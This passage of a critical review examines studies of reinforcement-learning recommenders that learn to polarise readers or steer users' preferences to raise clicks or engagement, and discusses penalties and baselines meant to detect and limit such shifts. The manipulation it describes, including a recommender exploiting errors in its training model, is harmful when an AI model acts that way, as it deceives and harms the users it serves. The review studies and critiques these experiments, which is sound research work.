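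Kasirzadeh and Evans found the reverse pattern for right-wing readers, so the recommender doesn't simply push everyone in one political direction. But the reversal can't be exact, because the recommender starts every session with an empty record and has to treat all readers alike until they respond. The left-wing articles it uses to profile right-wing readers also polarise them, so their first two phases overlap.

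The recommender learned the strategy only because it led to more clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired largely by this study, examines the case in which a designer deliberately gives the recommender incentives to manipulate its users.

The recommender showed no polarising phase with the centrist, whose preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that it had learned it could not influence this reader. They report that it recommended articles in proportion to the reader's initial preferences, which would mean about half centrist articles and a quarter from each side. That mixture would get about nine clicks in a session, whereas centrist articles alone would get 12, so a recommender that had identified the centrist should have shown only those. It seems more likely that the recommender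 often could not tell the readers apart. The plots are averages over 10,000 sessions, so the mixture could also come from sessions in which it misidentified the centrist as a partisan and chose articles accordingly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the trained recommender on four readers absent from its training. Two were more extreme partisans, with a 0.5 probability of clicking on their own side's articles and 0.05 for everything else. The other two disliked the centre. One clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.35, right-wing articles with 0.2 and centrist articles with 0.05, and the other had the left-wing and right-wing probabilities swapped. The same three phases appeared.

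This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the recommender receives only the six totals, not a reader's probabilities, and a new reader produces totals that the old readers could also have produced. It still shows that the strategy did not depend on the exact five profiles. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that the recommender learned essentially the same strategy in each of several retraining runs.

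### A simple policy that did about as well

The study compares the learned strategy with two others. One picks all 30 articles at random. The other picks the first 10 at random and then always shows the kind of article with the highest click rate so far in the session. Kasirzadeh and Evans liken the second to a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown rewards, and use it as an example of a good policy.

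The bandit earned about as much reward as the learned strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the learner kept arriving at an unsafe strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the similar scores also weaken the evidence that a learner can find a better policy by tampering than it could otherwise, which is what they had set out to test.

A rough calculation for the strong left reader suggests why the scores were close. Suppose the recommender uses eight articles for profiling, half of them left-wing and half centrist, then shows seven right-wing articles and finally 15 left-wing ones. With a factor of 1.055, it would get about 11.4 clicks. If it skipped the polarising phase and showed left-wing articles straight after profiling, it would get 10.8. The learned strategy adapts to the reader's clicks, so it may do better than this fixed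 schedule, but much of the advantage of tampering disappears when the recommender must use a quarter of the session to find out which readers to polarise.

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that a bandit may make a few polarising recommendations by chance, and it benefits from them. On average, three or four of its first 10 articles will be right-wing, enough to raise the strong left reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to about 0.48. If the bandit then shows only left-wing articles, it will get about 11.7 clicks, compared with 10 if the reader's preferences were fixed. The bandit sometimes settles on the wrong kind of article, so its real average will be lower, but a good part of its score may still come from the influence rule. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how many clicks a recommender could get without changing readers' preferences.

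The random policy polarises readers even more. It shows about 10 right-wing articles in a session, which would leave the strong left reader clicking on left-wing articles about two thirds of the time. With seven or eight, as in the learned strategy's second phase, the reader would do so about 60% of the time. A recommender that learns nothing may thus change this reader at least as much as one that tampers. The learned strategy is recognisable by the order of its articles, since it shows unpopular ones while there is still time to benefit from them and then stops.

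### Q-learning and the run that would settle the matter

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every combination of state and recommendation. With six totals and 30 articles, there are nearly five million estimates. Deep Q-learning, which estimates future reward with a neural network, is closer to what large platforms would use. They chose the older method because it provably converges towards the optimal policy, whereas a neural network might learn a good, safe policy even when a more profitable one that exploited tampering was available.

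That is a sensible choice for a first test, but it leaves the same gap that they criticised in the work of Krueger and colleagues. They accept that repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning would be valuable because it may be closer to industrial-scale learning.

The proof also doesn't quite cover the simulation. It requires the probability of each next state to depend only on the present state and the recommendation. In the simulation, that probability also depends on which reader the recommender has and how far that reader has changed. The six totals don't fully capture this because they leave out the order of events. For example, two clicks on left-wing articles give different evidence about the reader depending on whether they came before any right-wing articles or after five of them, but the totals may be identical. The learned strategy may therefore be good but not optimal, which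 would fit its odd treatment of the centrist.

The more important gap is that Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report the comparison their definition of exploitation requires, which is with a recommender that had the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. The centrist is a partial substitute, since this reader's preferences never change. But the centrist also has different tastes from the other readers, and the recommender that served the centrist had learned its strategy partly from readers whose preferences do change.

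Without that run, some of the right-wing articles in the second quarter could be ordinary exploration. The recommender has just tested left-wing and centrist articles, and if the reader has ignored them, a right-wing article is a reasonable next guess. The strong left reader will ignore four left-wing articles in a row about 13 per cent of the time. This could explain an occasional right-wing article, but is unlikely to explain a phase of mostly right-wing articles for readers who prefer left-wing ones. The evidence for tampering is therefore fairly strong even without the control arm, though how much of the behaviour the influence rule causes has not been measured.

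Exploitation should be easy to measure, because the experimenter only has to turn off the influence rule, by setting the polarisation factor to 1, and train the recommender again. Each setting would need several runs. Read literally, the definition counts a different recommendation in a single state as exploitation, and there are so many states that two runs under identical rules would probably differ somewhere by chance. A better measure would be how many more opposing articles the recommender shows to partisan readers with the influence rule on than with it off, compared with the variation between runs with the same setting.

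## Users who choose convenient preferences

Carroll and colleagues simulated users who choose at every step which preferences to hold next, unlike the readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, who have no say in how they change. These users favour preferences that their feed seems likely to satisfy, provided these aren't too far from what they already like. A recommender can therefore influence them by changing what they expect to see.

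### Tastes as directions on a circle

Carroll and colleagues represent each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle, which they divide into 36 bins of 10 degrees. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For a user whose preference is at 130°, engagement is 0.64 with an item at 80° and −0.77 with an item at 270°.

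The angles have no fixed meaning. In the slides for their conference talk, Carroll and colleagues give "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism" as examples of what different preferences might represent. They chose two dimensions because a circle is easy to plot. No preference on a circle is more extreme than another, so this simulation models users moving from one taste to another rather than becoming polarised.

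### One step

At each step the following happens:

1. The recommender shows the user a slate. This is not a list of particular items but a distribution over the 36 directions, which fixes what share of the feed each kind of content gets.
2. The user chooses an item. The probability of each choice is proportional to the item's share of the slate multiplied by e^(β cos θ), where θ is the angle between the item and the user's preference.
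3. The user forms a belief about future slates by cubing each share of the current slate and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
4. The user chooses the preferences to hold at the next step.

The choice rule in step 2 is a version of the conditional logit model, which is standard in economics. β controls how closely choices follow preferences. At β = 0, users ignore their tastes and choose each item in proportion to its share of the slate. At β = 1, if two items have equal shares, the user is about seven times as likely to choose a perfect match as an item in the opposite direction. At β = 4, the user is nearly 3,000 times as likely to. Carroll and colleagues call β a temperature, but "concentration" is a clearer name because a higher temperature usually makes choices more random, while a higher β makes them less random.

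Cubing makes users overestimate how much of the most common content they will see next. If 60 per cent of a slate is one kind of content and 40 per cent another, the user expects the next slate to be 77 per cent the first kind and 23 per cent the second. Carroll and colleagues base this on availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind. Cubing doesn't change an even split, so a user who sees an evenly mixed slate expects the next one to be evenly mixed too.

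Users must choose an item at every step. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and point out that one could add a "none of these" option to every slate. Without that option, a recommender can't get more clicks by changing users, because every step produces exactly one click. It can only get users to choose items that match their preferences better. The reward is the expected engagement, which the program calculates from the users' hidden preferences. A real platform would have to estimate expected engagement from behaviour.

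### Why one taste pays better

The program draws users' initial preferences from a bell curve centred on 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Concentration depends on a user's current preference, with a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. A user who comes to prefer content at 270° therefore chooses much less randomly than before.

Carroll and colleagues don't print what this is worth, but it follows from the choice rule. With an even slate, every item has the same share, so the shares cancel out and the average engagement is

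m(β) = Σ cos θ · e^(β cos θ) / Σ e^(β cos θ)

where both sums run over the 36 directions. At β = 0 this is zero, because the items a user likes and dislikes balance out. At β = 1 it is about 0.45, and at β = 4 about 0.86. (On a continuous circle, the same average is the ratio of two modified Bessel functions, I₁(β)/I₀(β), which gives the same figures.) At a concentration of 1, about one choice in five is an item more than 90° from the user's preference, which counts as negative engagement. At 4 it is fewer than one in a hundred.

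Content is spread evenly around the circle, so every taste has equally many matching items. Users at 270° yield a higher score only because their choices are more consistent. This builds into the program the premise of Russell's argument in *Human Compatible*, that predictable people yield a higher score.

However, the difference between 0.45 and 0.86 overstates the recommender's incentive, because the recommender doesn't have to show even slates. If it can show a bell-shaped slate with a standard deviation of 60°, centred on the user's preference, average engagement is about 0.74 at a concentration of 1 and 0.89 at a concentration of 4. Moving a user from 80° to 270° would then gain only 0.15 per step, because the recommender was already doing fairly well by showing the user what they liked.

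The recommender may also have to show some badly matched slates on the way. For a user with a concentration of 1, a slate centred 90° from their preference yields about 0.41, a third of a point less than a well-matched one. Making up for each such slate would take a little over two steps with the user at 270°. A myopic recommender would never choose such a slate, but one that gives later steps almost full weight might.

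### Stubborn users, despite the name

Step 4 adapts an economic theory from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges what they would do if they held it, partly by the new worldview and partly by their present one.

In the simulation, a user with preference u assigns each possible next preference u′ the value

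V(u′) = E[λ cos(x, u) + (1 − λ) cos(x, u′)]

where x is the next item the user expects to consume, cos(x, u) is the engagement it would bring under the present preference and E is the average over what x might be. The probability of adopting u′ is proportional to e raised to a multiple of V(u′). Carroll and colleagues give no value for that multiple, so a reader can work out which preferences a user will favour but not how quickly the user will get there.

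In Carroll and colleagues' formula, λ is the weight on a user's *current* preference. They set it to 0.9, which makes users stubborn, because nine tenths of the value of a new preference depends on how the resulting item would seem to them now. But they call λ "mindset flexibility" and describe it as how open users are to changing their preferences, which suggests the opposite. Bernheim and colleagues put λ in the same place in their own formula, and in their online appendix they call a person with the highest possible λ "maximally mindset inflexible".

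It is also unclear what determines x. Carroll and colleagues write that it comes from the slate the user expects. If x were a random item from that slate, whatever preferences the user adopted, the first term of the formula would be the same for every u′ and wouldn't affect the choice. Users would then forget their old preferences at every step, and with an even slate they would scatter all round the circle. But Carroll and colleagues report that users given even slates still drift towards particular preferences, so the program must do something else. In the theory of Bernheim and colleagues, a person who has adopted a new worldview acts on it, so x is most naturally read as the item the user would choose from the expected slate after adopting u′.

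On that reading, the value of a new preference under even slates is easy to calculate. It is

V(u′) = m × (λ cos φ + 1 − λ)

where φ is the angle between the old and new preferences, and m is the average engagement at the new one (0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°). For a user at 130°, this gives:

| Weight on current preference (λ) | Value of moving to 80° | Value of moving to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
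| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

These numbers help check what 0.9 means. Flexible users (λ = 0.1) would prefer 270° without any help from a recommender, because they would care mostly about their future satisfaction. Stubborn users at 130° prefer 80°, which is only 50° away, and strongly resist 270°, which is 140° away. The results from Carroll and colleagues fit stubborn users, because users who saw even slates mostly moved towards one attractor, and some recommenders drove them to the other, more profitable one.

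Stubborn users can still drift a long way, because the penalty for each small change is slight. Moving 10° lowers the term in brackets by only 1.4 per cent, so the move is worthwhile if it raises average engagement by slightly more than that. At the next step, the user judges everything from the new position and may move another 10°. The user never compares the final position with the original one. This is why the peaks in concentration act as attractors.

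The recommender has influence because the formula also includes the user's belief about future slates. If a user expects only items at 180°, they will consume the same thing whatever they come to like. Their present preference then doesn't affect which preference they choose next, and the best choice is 180°, the preference those items satisfy. Between this extreme and an even slate, a user's next preference depends on both the peaks in concentration and the feed they expect.

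Carroll and colleagues' main addition to the original theory is the user's belief about future feeds, and it makes a large difference. Bernheim and colleagues mostly model people who foresee that they may change their minds again, but they also analyse a naive person who picks each new worldview believing they will keep it forever. They prove that this person can only move to worldviews under which they are more satisfied with what they do, so if the number of possible actions is finite, the person must eventually stop changing. The simulated users are similarly short-sighted, though their choices are partly random. But the recommender controls the feed and can change which preferences look satisfying, so users no longer have a fixed ranking of preferences to move up.

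### Three recommenders and the same users

Carroll and colleagues compared what three recommenders did to the same group of users. One, called "random", actually shows the same even slate at every step. The other two learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One of these is myopic, with a discount factor of 0, and the other has a discount factor of 0.99. Both use a small recurrent neural network, which can retain information about earlier slates and choices, and choose among six bell-shaped slates with different centres and a standard deviation of 60°.

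The results were these:

- With even slates, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted mostly towards the attractor at 80°.
- The long-horizon recommender drove users strongly away from where they had started and concentrated them in one small region, around the attractor at 270°.
- The myopic recommender had the same kind of effect as the long-horizon one, but it was much less pronounced.

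The comparison between the myopic and long-horizon recommenders is more informative. Both had the same users, slates and training set-up, and only the discount factor differed. The extra movement towards 270° is therefore good evidence that the long-horizon recommender acted on the value of later engagement, although Carroll and colleagues don't report how much the outcome varies when they train the same recommender again. The myopic recommender's effect on users must be a by-product of how it served them at the time, and only the difference between the two recommenders needs a longer horizon to explain it. Krueger and colleagues' news service didn't separate these two sources of drift.

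The comparison with even slates is harder to interpret, because the trained recommenders could not show an even slate. All six of their slates have a peak, and cubing makes users expect a narrower peak next time, with a standard deviation of about 35°. Some of the difference may therefore come from the kind of slate rather than from learning. A recommender that picked one of the six slates at random would be a good control. Carroll and colleagues used a similar recommender, which chose at random among peaked slates, to generate half of the data for their learned user model, but they don't show where users' preferences ended up under it.

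Anyone rebuilding the experiment would also have to guess where the six peaks are. Carroll and colleagues list the centres as 0°, 60°, …, 260°, 320°, but 260 is not a multiple of 60. Six evenly spaced slates could run from 0° to 300° or from 20° to 320°. The second layout would centre one slate on the attractor at 80° and another only 10° from the attractor at 270°. For users who start at 130°, the nearest slate would be centred on 120° in the first layout and 140° in the second. This could affect where a myopic recommender takes them, since it would tend to choose the slate closest to their current preferences.

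At every step, the trained recommenders also received estimates of the user's preferences from a program that used the exact rules governing the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues did this to speed up training, and they note that it doesn't change which policy is best, because a perfect learner could infer everything in the estimates from the user's history. But it does make a good policy easier to find. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had to spend part of each session working out what kind of user it had, whereas these could start steering users as soon as they had learned how.

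Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which "an RL system would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences", and that some real settings may lack this property. Their main aim was to test methods for predicting and penalising such shifts in preferences, so they needed a recommender that reliably caused them. The result shows that an ordinary reinforcement learner can find and act on an incentive to manipulate preferences when that incentive is strong enough.

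The starting point is important in that arrangement because users at 130° are close enough to 80° to drift there by themselves, which makes the recommender's shift to 270° stand out. If they had started at 200°, the same formula would favour 270° with even slates too (0.35, against −0.16 for 80°). The long-horizon recommender would have had the same incentive, but it would have pushed users in the direction they were already going, and a plot of their preferences might not have looked alarming.

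It is also unclear whether users at 270° are worse off. Carroll and colleagues define engagement as the value a user gets from an item, and by that measure these users are better off because they more often choose items they like. Carroll and colleagues reply that engagement is not the same as actual value, and they ask how the result would look if the circle represented political views. The concern is fair, but the simulation doesn't represent welfare apart from engagement, so it can't show whether these users are worse off. Carroll and colleagues therefore judge recommenders by a separate measure, which is how well the items users choose would have suited their initial preferences, or the preferences they would have developed with even slates.

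## Estimating and penalising preference shifts when the true preferences are known

Carroll and colleagues wanted to test a method that would let a platform use its own logs to predict, before deploying a new recommender, how that recommender would change the platform's users. In the simulation, the method receives only slates and choices, and the experimenters can then compare its estimates with the preferences stored in the program.

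### From choices to preferences

The method's main component is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It takes the slates a user has seen and the items the user has chosen, and predicts the user's preference at the next step as a probability distribution over the circle. The distribution combines four bell-shaped curves, so it can represent a user who probably prefers 80° but may prefer 270°.

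Logs contain no preferences to train on, so Carroll and colleagues convert the belief into a prediction about something the logs do contain. They assume that the choice model is known, and calculate the probability that the user will choose item x as

P(x | slate, history) = Σ P(x | u, slate) × P(u | history)

where the sum runs over all possible preferences u. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a user prefers 80° and a 30 per cent chance that the user prefers 270°, and the next slate is split evenly between those two kinds of content. Under the choice model described earlier, a user at 80° picks the matching item about 88 per cent of the time, and a user at 270° almost never picks the 80° item. The predicted chance of the 80° item is therefore about 62 per cent. If the user picks the other item, training adjusts the network to give 270° more weight after similar histories.

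The trained network can then simulate a recommender that no user has met:

1. The new recommender picks a slate, given the history so far.
2. The network and the choice model give a probability for each item, and the program draws a choice.
3. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats the process.

Averaging over many such runs gives an estimate of how preferences would evolve under the new recommender. The network learns from the data how users change, so nobody has to write an influence rule. Krueger and colleagues had to write both the influence rule and the choice model, as did Kasirzadeh and Evans.

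The penalty described below also needs a counterfactual estimate of what a particular user's preferences would have been if another recommender had served them from the start. Carroll and colleagues trained two more networks for this. One infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other uses that estimate to predict how the user would have changed with different slates.

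Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 to test them. In half of the histories, the recommender showed a randomly chosen peaked slate at every step. In the other half, it showed an even slate 80 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen peaked slate the rest of the time.

### How accurate the estimates were

The benchmark was a program given the exact rules that govern the simulated users. It kept a probability for every internal state a user could be in, updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice, and then projected them forward using the true rules for how the states change. No method could do better on average with the same data, so any shortfall in the network's performance comes from having to learn those rules.

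The network predicted users' next preferences about as well as this benchmark. Carroll and colleagues then used it to simulate 1,000 users who see only even slates, and their preferences drifted similarly to those of 1,000 users in the actual simulation. They describe this as a test on a recommender for which they had no training data. But when a recommender shows an even slate with probability 0.8 at each of 10 steps, about 11 per cent of its histories contain only even slates. Roughly 400 of the 7,500 training histories would therefore have looked exactly like the test recommender's. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately made the data similar to the random recommender's, to represent a platform that has already used something close to the policy it considers safe. They also hope that real logs, which come from many different recommenders, would help the network generalise. Their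 counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate, which they attribute partly to the change of recommender.

They also tested the estimates with a wrong choice model by changing how the concentration (how closely choices follow preferences) varies around the circle. The estimates stayed close to the benchmark, although larger errors made them worse. More accurate choice models also predicted choices better, so a platform could improve its model by comparing its predictions with the choices it observes.

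This was a mild test, because the wrong model had the same form as the right one. The student who clicked on political articles because his friends were in the cover photos doesn't fit this choice rule at any concentration. Carroll and colleagues also didn't use the wrong model to train or score any recommenders.

A deeper difficulty is that different beliefs about preferences can predict the same choices. For example, with even slates, a user who definitely prefers 80° and has a concentration of 1 makes a very similar spread of choices to one who has a concentration of 4 and whose preference could be anywhere in a bell curve around 80° with a standard deviation of about 65°. The network has only the assumed choice model to determine which description is right. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may be unidentifiable in this way, even with the correct choice model, but say this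 caused no trouble in their experiments because using bell-shaped curves led the network to reasonable beliefs. They could check this against the true preferences, which a platform wouldn't have. Better predictions of choices wouldn't help a platform decide between two beliefs that predict the same ones.

They think some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. The alternative they mention is to judge recommenders by predicted behaviour instead of preferences, which would lose the distinction between what users do and what they want.

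### Two safe shifts and a penalty

Predicting a change doesn't show whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose a few courses of preference change that they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define harmful changes. In the first safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people change their minds all the time. The second is the natural preference shift, the change users would undergo with even slates.

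The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[cos(xₜ, uₜ) − cos(xₜ, uₜ*)]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preference and uₜ* is the preference the user would have had under the safe shift. If a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270°, and the user chooses an item at 270°, the item is worth 1 to the user now but would have been worth −0.77 to the user at the start. That step adds 1.77 to the distance from initial preferences.

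The formula measures how well the chosen items would have suited the user's safe preferences, not how far apart the preferences are. If a user's preference moves from 130° to 230° and the user then chooses items at 180°, the distance is zero, because the items are 50° from both preferences. The distance is negative when the items suit the safe preference better than the actual one. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one.

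The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Since both distances contain the engagement term, the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the same items: their value under the user's present preferences, under the initial preferences and under the natural preference shift. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight, which is the same as multiplying each distance by a third before subtracting it. In effect, three versions of the user vote on every item. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds the distance to the reward. Taken literally this would encourage manipulation, but their derivation subtracts it, and the results fit the derivation.)

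### What the penalty achieved and what it cost

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders with full access to the simulated users and their true preferences. Each figure is the total for a run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The training histories were 10 steps long, and in a run of that length each of the three separate scores could be at most 10.

| Recommender | Present preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural shift | Sum |
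|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start and that they would have mildly disliked if their preferences had changed naturally. With the penalty, the items they chose were worth considerably more under both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed naturally.

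The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The ordinary myopic recommender achieved higher engagement than the penalised one. A platform that cared only about engagement would therefore do better to return to myopic recommendation than to adopt the penalty, and would also avoid the worst of the manipulation.

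The penalised long-horizon recommender also scored higher on users' initial preferences (6.21) than on their present ones (5.28), so its distance from the first safe shift is −0.93. Users' preferences changed under this recommender, but it kept serving content that suited their old preferences better than their new ones. Whether that is a success depends on how much weight the old preferences should have.

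The summed score of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Its higher score shows that the training worked and that the sum is not entirely incompatible with engagement, but not that the sum measures what is good for users. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge between several reasonable definitions of value. They also point out that the plots of users' preferences look better with the penalty, but "better" here means closer to the initial preferences or the natural shift, which is what the penalty rewards.

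The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders avoids the first problem because neither was trained on the sum. The long-horizon recommender scored 6.33 on the sum and the myopic one 9.69, so the lower score went to the recommender that moved users furthest. A further test, which Carroll and colleagues don't report, would be to leave one safe shift out of training and use it only for scoring.

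### When the learned model takes the place of the users

Carroll and colleagues then repeated the experiment as a platform would have to run it, with the learned model in place of the simulated users, first for scoring and then for training. The results for the long-horizon recommenders were:

| Trained on | Penalty | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
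| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The most encouraging figure is the 15.52 for the recommender that trained entirely on the learned model, with estimated penalties. It did nearly as well with the simulated users as one that had trained on them directly. The estimated sums also put both penalised recommenders far ahead of both unpenalised ones, the comparison a designer would care about most.

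The estimates keep the same order within each pair of recommenders trained with and without the penalty, but not across all four, contrary to what Carroll and colleagues write. The penalised recommender trained on the simulated users is best by the true sum, while the penalised one trained on the learned model is best by the estimated sum. The differences are small, but they are in the direction to expect if a recommender learns to exploit errors in the model it trains on.

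The learned model was least accurate for the unpenalised recommenders, the ones most important to detect. It overestimated the sums of the two unpenalised recommenders by 2.58 and 3.81, and underestimated those of the penalised ones by 1.18 and 0.37. For the unpenalised recommender trained on simulated users, it estimated the natural-shift score at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. It thus predicted that users would choose items that suited their natural preferences fairly well, when the items they chose didn't suit those preferences at all. The likely reason is that the training data contain slates chosen at random, but no recommender that repeatedly pushes a user in one direction.

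The same error makes the penalty's effect on engagement look too small. For the recommenders trained on simulated users, the penalty reduces estimated engagement by only 0.16, from 5.58 to 5.42, but it reduces true engagement by 2.21. A company that relied on these estimates would not discover most of the loss until it deployed the recommender.

### Which preferences should count

All of this depends on accepting the two safe shifts. The random feed is the more ambitious of them. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people would change if they had direct access to all content and could take it all in, without a recommender narrowing it down. No such people exist, so the researchers settle for a random feed, which at least doesn't depend on the recommender's choices.

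In the simulation this is a good approximation, because an even slate contains every kind of content in equal shares. On a real platform, a random feed would show a person a few items out of millions, most of them irrelevant. Someone without a recommender would more likely search, ask friends or follow a favourite writer. Past recommenders have also shaped the available content, because people who make videos for a living make the kind that those recommenders promoted. Even in the simulation, the natural shift takes most users to 80° only because Carroll and colleagues put an attractor there.

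Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning behind safe shifts promising but the execution lacking. Their main objection, which would apply to any baseline of this kind, is that people welcome some changes in their preferences and regret others, and knowing what caused a change isn't enough to tell which kind it is. They therefore argue that a recommender has to learn users' meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy mushroom dishes would probably score badly on both safe shifts, even though he wants that change.

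Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing content likely to change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They concede that the recommender might then influence users' meta-preferences instead, and they leave open how easy that would be.

The simulated users show another difficulty with asking for consent, which is that a user's answer depends on whether the recommender asks about the next step or about the preferences the user will end up with. These users have meta-preferences of a sort, because at every step they rank the preferences they could hold next. A stubborn user at 130° would refuse to go to 270° if asked at the start. But the long-horizon recommender gets users there by small steps, and users tend to favour each step at the time.

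Three of the researchers behind the 2022 study later criticised its yardsticks themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the user's way of evaluating outcomes can change along with everything else. The designer must then decide which version of the user evaluates each step. They compare eight answers, and these include all three terms of the 2022 sum:

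- **Present preferences** reward the system for making users easier to satisfy.
- **Initial preferences** can lock users into views they would have outgrown. They can also *cause* change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.
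- **The natural shift** avoids some of the lock-in, but the system can no longer help people to improve on the way they would have changed without it. It also fails Derek, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone.

The eight answers don't include the sum of these three, but another of the paper's examples shows how it would work. A system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his ordinary state. The ordinary Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the believing Bob at +100. Suppose both value doing nothing at zero. If Bob starts in his ordinary state, his initial and natural preferences always oppose the conspiracy theories and outweigh those of the believer he might become, so hedging between the three protects him. If he starts as a believer, his initial and present preferences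 outweigh his natural ones, which are the preferences he would have had if left to recover. Hedging then fails, because the best policy under the sum is to keep him a believer for good.

The 2024 paper also offers a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the user it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects both Bobs from harm by their own standards, but it also prevents the system from helping either of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight answers either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They add that the same numbers could describe a case in which the influence seems good, so the mathematics alone cannot identify the right standard. They also accept that letting users evaluate changes in their own preferences, as Ashton and Franklin want, might help to identify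 legitimate influence.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Carroll, Ashton and Franklin co-wrote *Beyond preferences in AI alignment* (2025) with Zhi-Xuan. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), that paper argues that preferences are stand-ins for people's values, norms and reasons and shouldn't themselves be the target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise holds that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, which requires knowing what caused the change.

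Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to the 2024 paper, objecting that its strict rule always accepts inaction and would probably recommend it in most real situations. In their view, influence is normal and unavoidable, so designers should use meta-preferences to limit how a system may change people. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and another requires that the person, looking back at the end, should not regret how things went. The second would not protect Bob the believer, who would look back with approval. Kanwal and Tran also want explicit bounds on manipulation, and in a case like Bob's, protection would have to come mostly from those bounds.

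The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues bear on the other yardstick, initial preferences. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that pulls their values towards its own, possibly outdated, model of them, while the person also learns from a society whose norms are changing. If social influence and random exploration are left out, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind those norms by

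(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

where v is how far the norms move per step, w is how quickly the person learns from society, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its model. When α equals λ, the assistant doubles the gap. When α is 10 times λ, the gap is 11 times as large. An assistant that never updates its model, which is the closest case to judging everything by initial preferences, makes the gap grow for as long as the norms keep moving.

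Tomašev and colleagues' model assumes that society is moving in the right direction, so falling behind always counts as a loss. They acknowledge that a strong pull towards older values might protect people when norms are shifting in a harmful direction, such as towards the erosion of human rights.

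## Why the authors did not use standard simulation platforms

All three groups wrote their simulated users from scratch, although researchers could already download general-purpose simulators for testing recommenders. RecoGym and Virtual-Taobao appeared in 2018. RecSim followed in September 2019, a year before Krueger and colleagues released their news service. RecSim NG came out in March 2021, six months before Kasirzadeh and Evans first circulated their study.

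*T-RECS* (2021), which presents another simulator, makes the usual argument for sharing such tools, which is that most studies of recommenders' effects on society use one-off programs, and this repeats engineering work and makes bugs more likely. Shared, running code would probably have settled the inconsistencies in all three studies, such as the accuracies that Krueger and colleagues' equations cannot produce.

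### What the platforms offered

A platform suits these experiments if recommendations can change something lasting about a user, the experimenter can observe the change, and a learner that might exploit the change can be connected to the platform.

RecoGym is unsuitable for this test. Its simulated users browse a site by themselves and occasionally see a recommendation or an advert. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced RecSim, says that a researcher can configure how RecoGym's users respond but cannot make their state change. RecoGym is designed for a bandit-style learner, which gets feedback on each recommendation separately.

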